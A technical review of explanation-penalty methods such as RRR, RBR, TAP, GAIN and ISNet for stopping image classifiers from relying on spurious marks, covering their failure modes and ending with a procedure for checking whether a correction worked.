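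Both penalties worked on Decoy MNIST with a two-layer network. On the chest X-rays, RBR failed with VGG-16 and RRR failed with DenseNet121. Both networks scored well until the tags were swapped. On the knee X-rays, both penalties left the networks clearly dependent on the tags. Depth does not fully explain the failures, since VGG-16 was among the networks that failed.

Their own method, the targeted activation penalty (TAP), does not use attributions. It penalizes the activations of the convolutional layers wherever the mask marks a spurious feature:

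$$L_{\text{TAP}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\lVert D(M, l) \odot A^{l} \big\rVert_1$$

A^l is the sum of layer l's activations over its channels, and D(M, l) is the mask M, slightly enlarged and then shrunk to the size of that layer. Computing the penalty takes only a forward pass, so VGG-16 still trained at 11.8 batches per second. Reassigning the tags had little effect on any of the three networks trained with TAP, which performed about as well as networks trained on images without tags.

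Friedrich and colleagues found that arbitrary masks were nearly as effective as correct ones for CDEP on Decoy MNIST, but such masks worked less well for TAP. With random masks on the chest X-rays, two of the three TAP networks still relied on the tags, which suggests that TAP's success depends on penalizing the right region.

TAP has weaker support from theory than from experiments. Zhang and colleagues prove that penalizing every position a pixel can reach can set that pixel's input gradient to zero. After three layers of 3-by-3 filters, that area is seven positions wide. In practice they enlarge the mask by only one pixel on each side, so information about the tag can still spread to positions the penalty doesn't cover.

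Two details could have put RRR at a disadvantage. The search for λ stopped at 1, although Shao and colleagues used 10 for RRR on Decoy MNIST. The printed formula also takes the gradient of the summed outputs, whereas Ross and colleagues used log probabilities. If the outputs were probabilities, they would always sum to 1, so the gradient and the penalty would be zero. The code presumably does something else, since RRR worked on the digits, but it is worth checking before relying on the comparison.

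Each comparison of the penalties involved developers of a method it tested, so none is fully independent. The results still agree that RRR works on small images with a square in the corner, but the developers of TAP and ISNet both found that it often fails on larger images with deeper networks.

### How a penalty can fall without a correction

An invented example shows how a network can satisfy a penalty and keep its shortcut. Let u be a hidden unit that outputs 1 if an image contains a misleading mark and 0 if it doesn't. The mark affects the rest of the network only through u. The next layer has two units, and both feed the logit:

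$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(10u - 4) \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(10u - 5) \qquad \text{logit} = 4h_1 - 4h_2$$

With the mark, h₁ is 6, h₂ is 5 and the logit is 4. Without it, all three are 0. The mark therefore adds 4 to the logit, but a slight change in u near 1 changes h₁ and h₂ equally and leaves the logit where it is. The attribution methods score u as follows when the mark is present:

| Measure | Value for u |
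|---|---|
| Actual fall in the logit without the mark | 4 |
| Gradient | 0 |
| LRP-0 relevance | 0 |
| LRP-ε relevance with ε = 0.01 | 0.013 |
| LRP-z⁺ relevance | 24 |
| CD score | 4 |

The RRR penalty on the mark is zero, and so is the RBR penalty, because RBR multiplies by the gradient. CD gives the right answer here because it measures what the mark's full value produces. However, CD misses features that only suppress a unit, as the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ − x₂) showed.

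In larger networks, researchers have seen penalties fall in three ways without a proper correction.

*Faster ISNet* reports that, on the photographs of 120 dog breeds, RRR shrank the gradients throughout the image instead of shifting the network's focus to the dog. A developer can detect this by dividing the average attribution on the masked area by the average on the object, and comparing the ratio before and after the correction. If both averages fall by the same factor, the ratio stays the same.

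Testing with the feature reversed can reveal the same problem. Bassi and colleagues added geometric shapes to photographs of faces and trained networks to recognize attributes such as smiles. RRR's macro F1 fell to 0.557 with misleading shapes. It was 0.794 with the shapes present and 0.770 without them, and that small difference alone would have suggested a successful correction.

**Grad-CAM heatmaps hide the use of the background.** Guided attention inference networks (GAIN) train on Grad-CAM heatmaps, which come from a late convolutional layer. By that layer, a unit at the dog's position can also carry information from the corner of the image. The network can therefore use a mark in the corner while the heatmap highlights only the dog. The ISNet developers tested an extended version of GAIN on planted marks:

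| Task | Measure | Mark present | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dog breeds | Macro F1 | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| Chest X-rays | Macro F1 | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| Faces | Macro F1 | 0.886 | 0.773 | 0.633 |
| 120 dog breeds | AUC | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.803 |

GAIN did not use the mark on the 120-breed task but relied on it heavily on the three-breed task, so a correction that works on one task may fail on another. A clean Grad-CAM heatmap together with a drop in performance when the mark changes suggests that the model still relies on the mark. A method that traces the output back to individual pixels may also show the mark.

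**The network stops using the image.** A network that always gives the same prediction has no attributions to penalize. Training with expected gradients on ColorMNIST produced such a network. Comparing scores with the feature present, removed and reversed won't reveal this failure, because a constant prediction scores the same in all three cases. A version of ISNet that penalized the gradient times the input came close to the same failure on the 120 breeds, with an AUC of 0.55 in every test, where chance is 0.5. The developer therefore has to check the score itself and count how often the network predicts each class.

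### Are LRP penalties immune?

*Faster ISNet* says that training on Grad-CAM heatmaps can make them deceptive but that "LRP optimization is immune to it". Bassi and colleagues argue that a mark in the background can affect a logit only through a chain of units. LRP approximates how each unit influences the next, so relevance should flow back along the same chain to the mark. If training stops relevance from reaching the background, it should also stop the background from influencing the logit.

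The invented network above is a counterexample. Under LRP-ε, h₁ passes a relevance of 39.93 back to u and h₂ passes back −39.92. These nearly cancel, so u gets a relevance of only about 0.01 in the heatmap despite having an effect of 4 on the logit. This cancellation happens within the heatmap for a single logit, unlike the one that the Dual ISNet guards against.

The original, Selective and Stochastic ISNets penalize LRP-ε heatmaps, so they could miss this shortcut. Using LRP-zᴮ in the first layer would not help, because the relevance has already disappeared before it reaches u. The Dual ISNet would detect the shortcut through its LRP-z⁺ heatmap. Deep supervision could also detect the shortcut if it covered the layer containing h₁ and h₂, whose relevances are 24 and −20.

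Training doesn't seem to have produced many such units. None of the three faster ISNets relied on the numbers planted in the dog photographs. The original ISNet had a macro F1 of 0.807 on the faces and 0.775 on the X-rays whether the shapes were present, removed or reversed. These results are good evidence that LRP penalties are more reliable than penalties on Grad-CAM or input gradients for the shortcuts tested, but they don't show that LRP penalties always work. The results also depend on ISNet's safeguards against empty heatmaps and against shortcuts that lower the other classes' logits.

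### Does high relevance mean reliance?

A model may rely on a shortcut even when the score is low, and the watermark study by Clark and colleagues suggests that a high score does not prove that it does. They prepared each test image with and without the watermark and applied five attribution methods, including LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. For each image, they divided the average absolute attribution in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image.

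This ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on the biased or the balanced images explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained only on images without the watermark. The heatmaps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network.

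The clearest case is the network trained on balanced images, whose AUC was almost the same in all three tests. The watermark was therefore not acting as a shortcut, but the network's heatmaps still highlighted it. Clark and colleagues suggest that a network may use watermark pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. Penalizing that use could lower accuracy for no benefit.

The AUC of the network trained without watermarks fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half the test images had a watermark, so the watermark did change its predictions. High relevance on the watermark may correctly reflect that effect, even though the network never learned to associate the watermark with dogs. The study therefore does not show that the attributions are wrong about what affects the output.

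The figure of 2% to 3% may also understate the difference between the networks. It appears to cover images both with and without the watermark, and most of the variation among those comes from the watermark's presence. The share could be higher among watermarked images alone. But for most methods, the plots for the biased and balanced networks are hard to tell apart, so a developer would have little chance of telling which network produced a single heatmap.

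In another test directly relevant to LRP penalties, Clark and colleagues inverted the encoding so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The images contained the same information, and the networks classified them about equally well. But under LRP-ε, the watermark's area now received less relevance with the watermark than without it. This would be expected from a method that multiplies by the pixel value, because the watermark brightens the image and bright pixels are now close to 0.

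An LRP-ε penalty could therefore act strongly or weakly on the same mark, depending on the encoding. LRP-zᴮ avoids this in the first layer. It measures each pixel from its lowest value if the weight is positive and from its highest if the weight is negative, so inverting both the pixels and the weights leaves the relevance unchanged.

Clark and colleagues tested one type of convolutional network and did not train any with an explanation penalty. Their results weaken evidence that comes from heatmaps alone, such as the cleaner saliency maps that Shao and colleagues reported for RBR. They don't cast doubt on ISNet's scores with reversed marks, because those scores do not depend on heatmaps.

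### A checking procedure

The following checks start with the network's behavior and use heatmaps mainly to suggest further tests.

1. **Change the spurious feature and measure the output.** By the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, a network does not rely on the feature if its output stays the same whichever label's version of the feature an image contains. The developer should insert each version beside every class and record both the average change in probability and the share of predictions that change. Accuracy alone can miss changes that help some images and harm others. A control edit of similar size, like the inpainting that Nauta and colleagues used for the patches, shows how much of the change comes from the editing.

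2. **Test with the feature present, removed and reversed.** The scores should be close to each other and well above chance. If possible, the developer should also train an ordinary network on images without the feature, to see how high the score could be. Several training runs are necessary because a penalty can work in one run and collapse in another.

3. **Inspect the network with a method that the penalty did not use.** The best choice is a method with a different blind spot, such as CD after training with RRR or LRP-ε. It helps to compare the corrected and uncorrected networks on the same image, and the same image with and without the feature, since a conspicuous mark can attract high scores in any network. If a heatmap highlights something unexpected, the developer can change that part of the image and repeat the first check.

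4. **Look for the next shortcut.** One way is to cover the object in every image with a plain box and train a separate classifier on what remains. If it predicts the labels better than chance, the background still contains usable clues. Bassi and colleagues cite a study that identified which data set X-rays came from after removing the lungs. The box should have the same size and position in every image, since the outline of an erased area can be a clue too. *Faster ISNet* reports that the pipeline that erases the background relied on the erased areas and the borders of the lungs.

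If the last check finds another shortcut, the developer can add it to the masks and train again. The larger masks change the size of the penalty, so the developer has to choose λ again.
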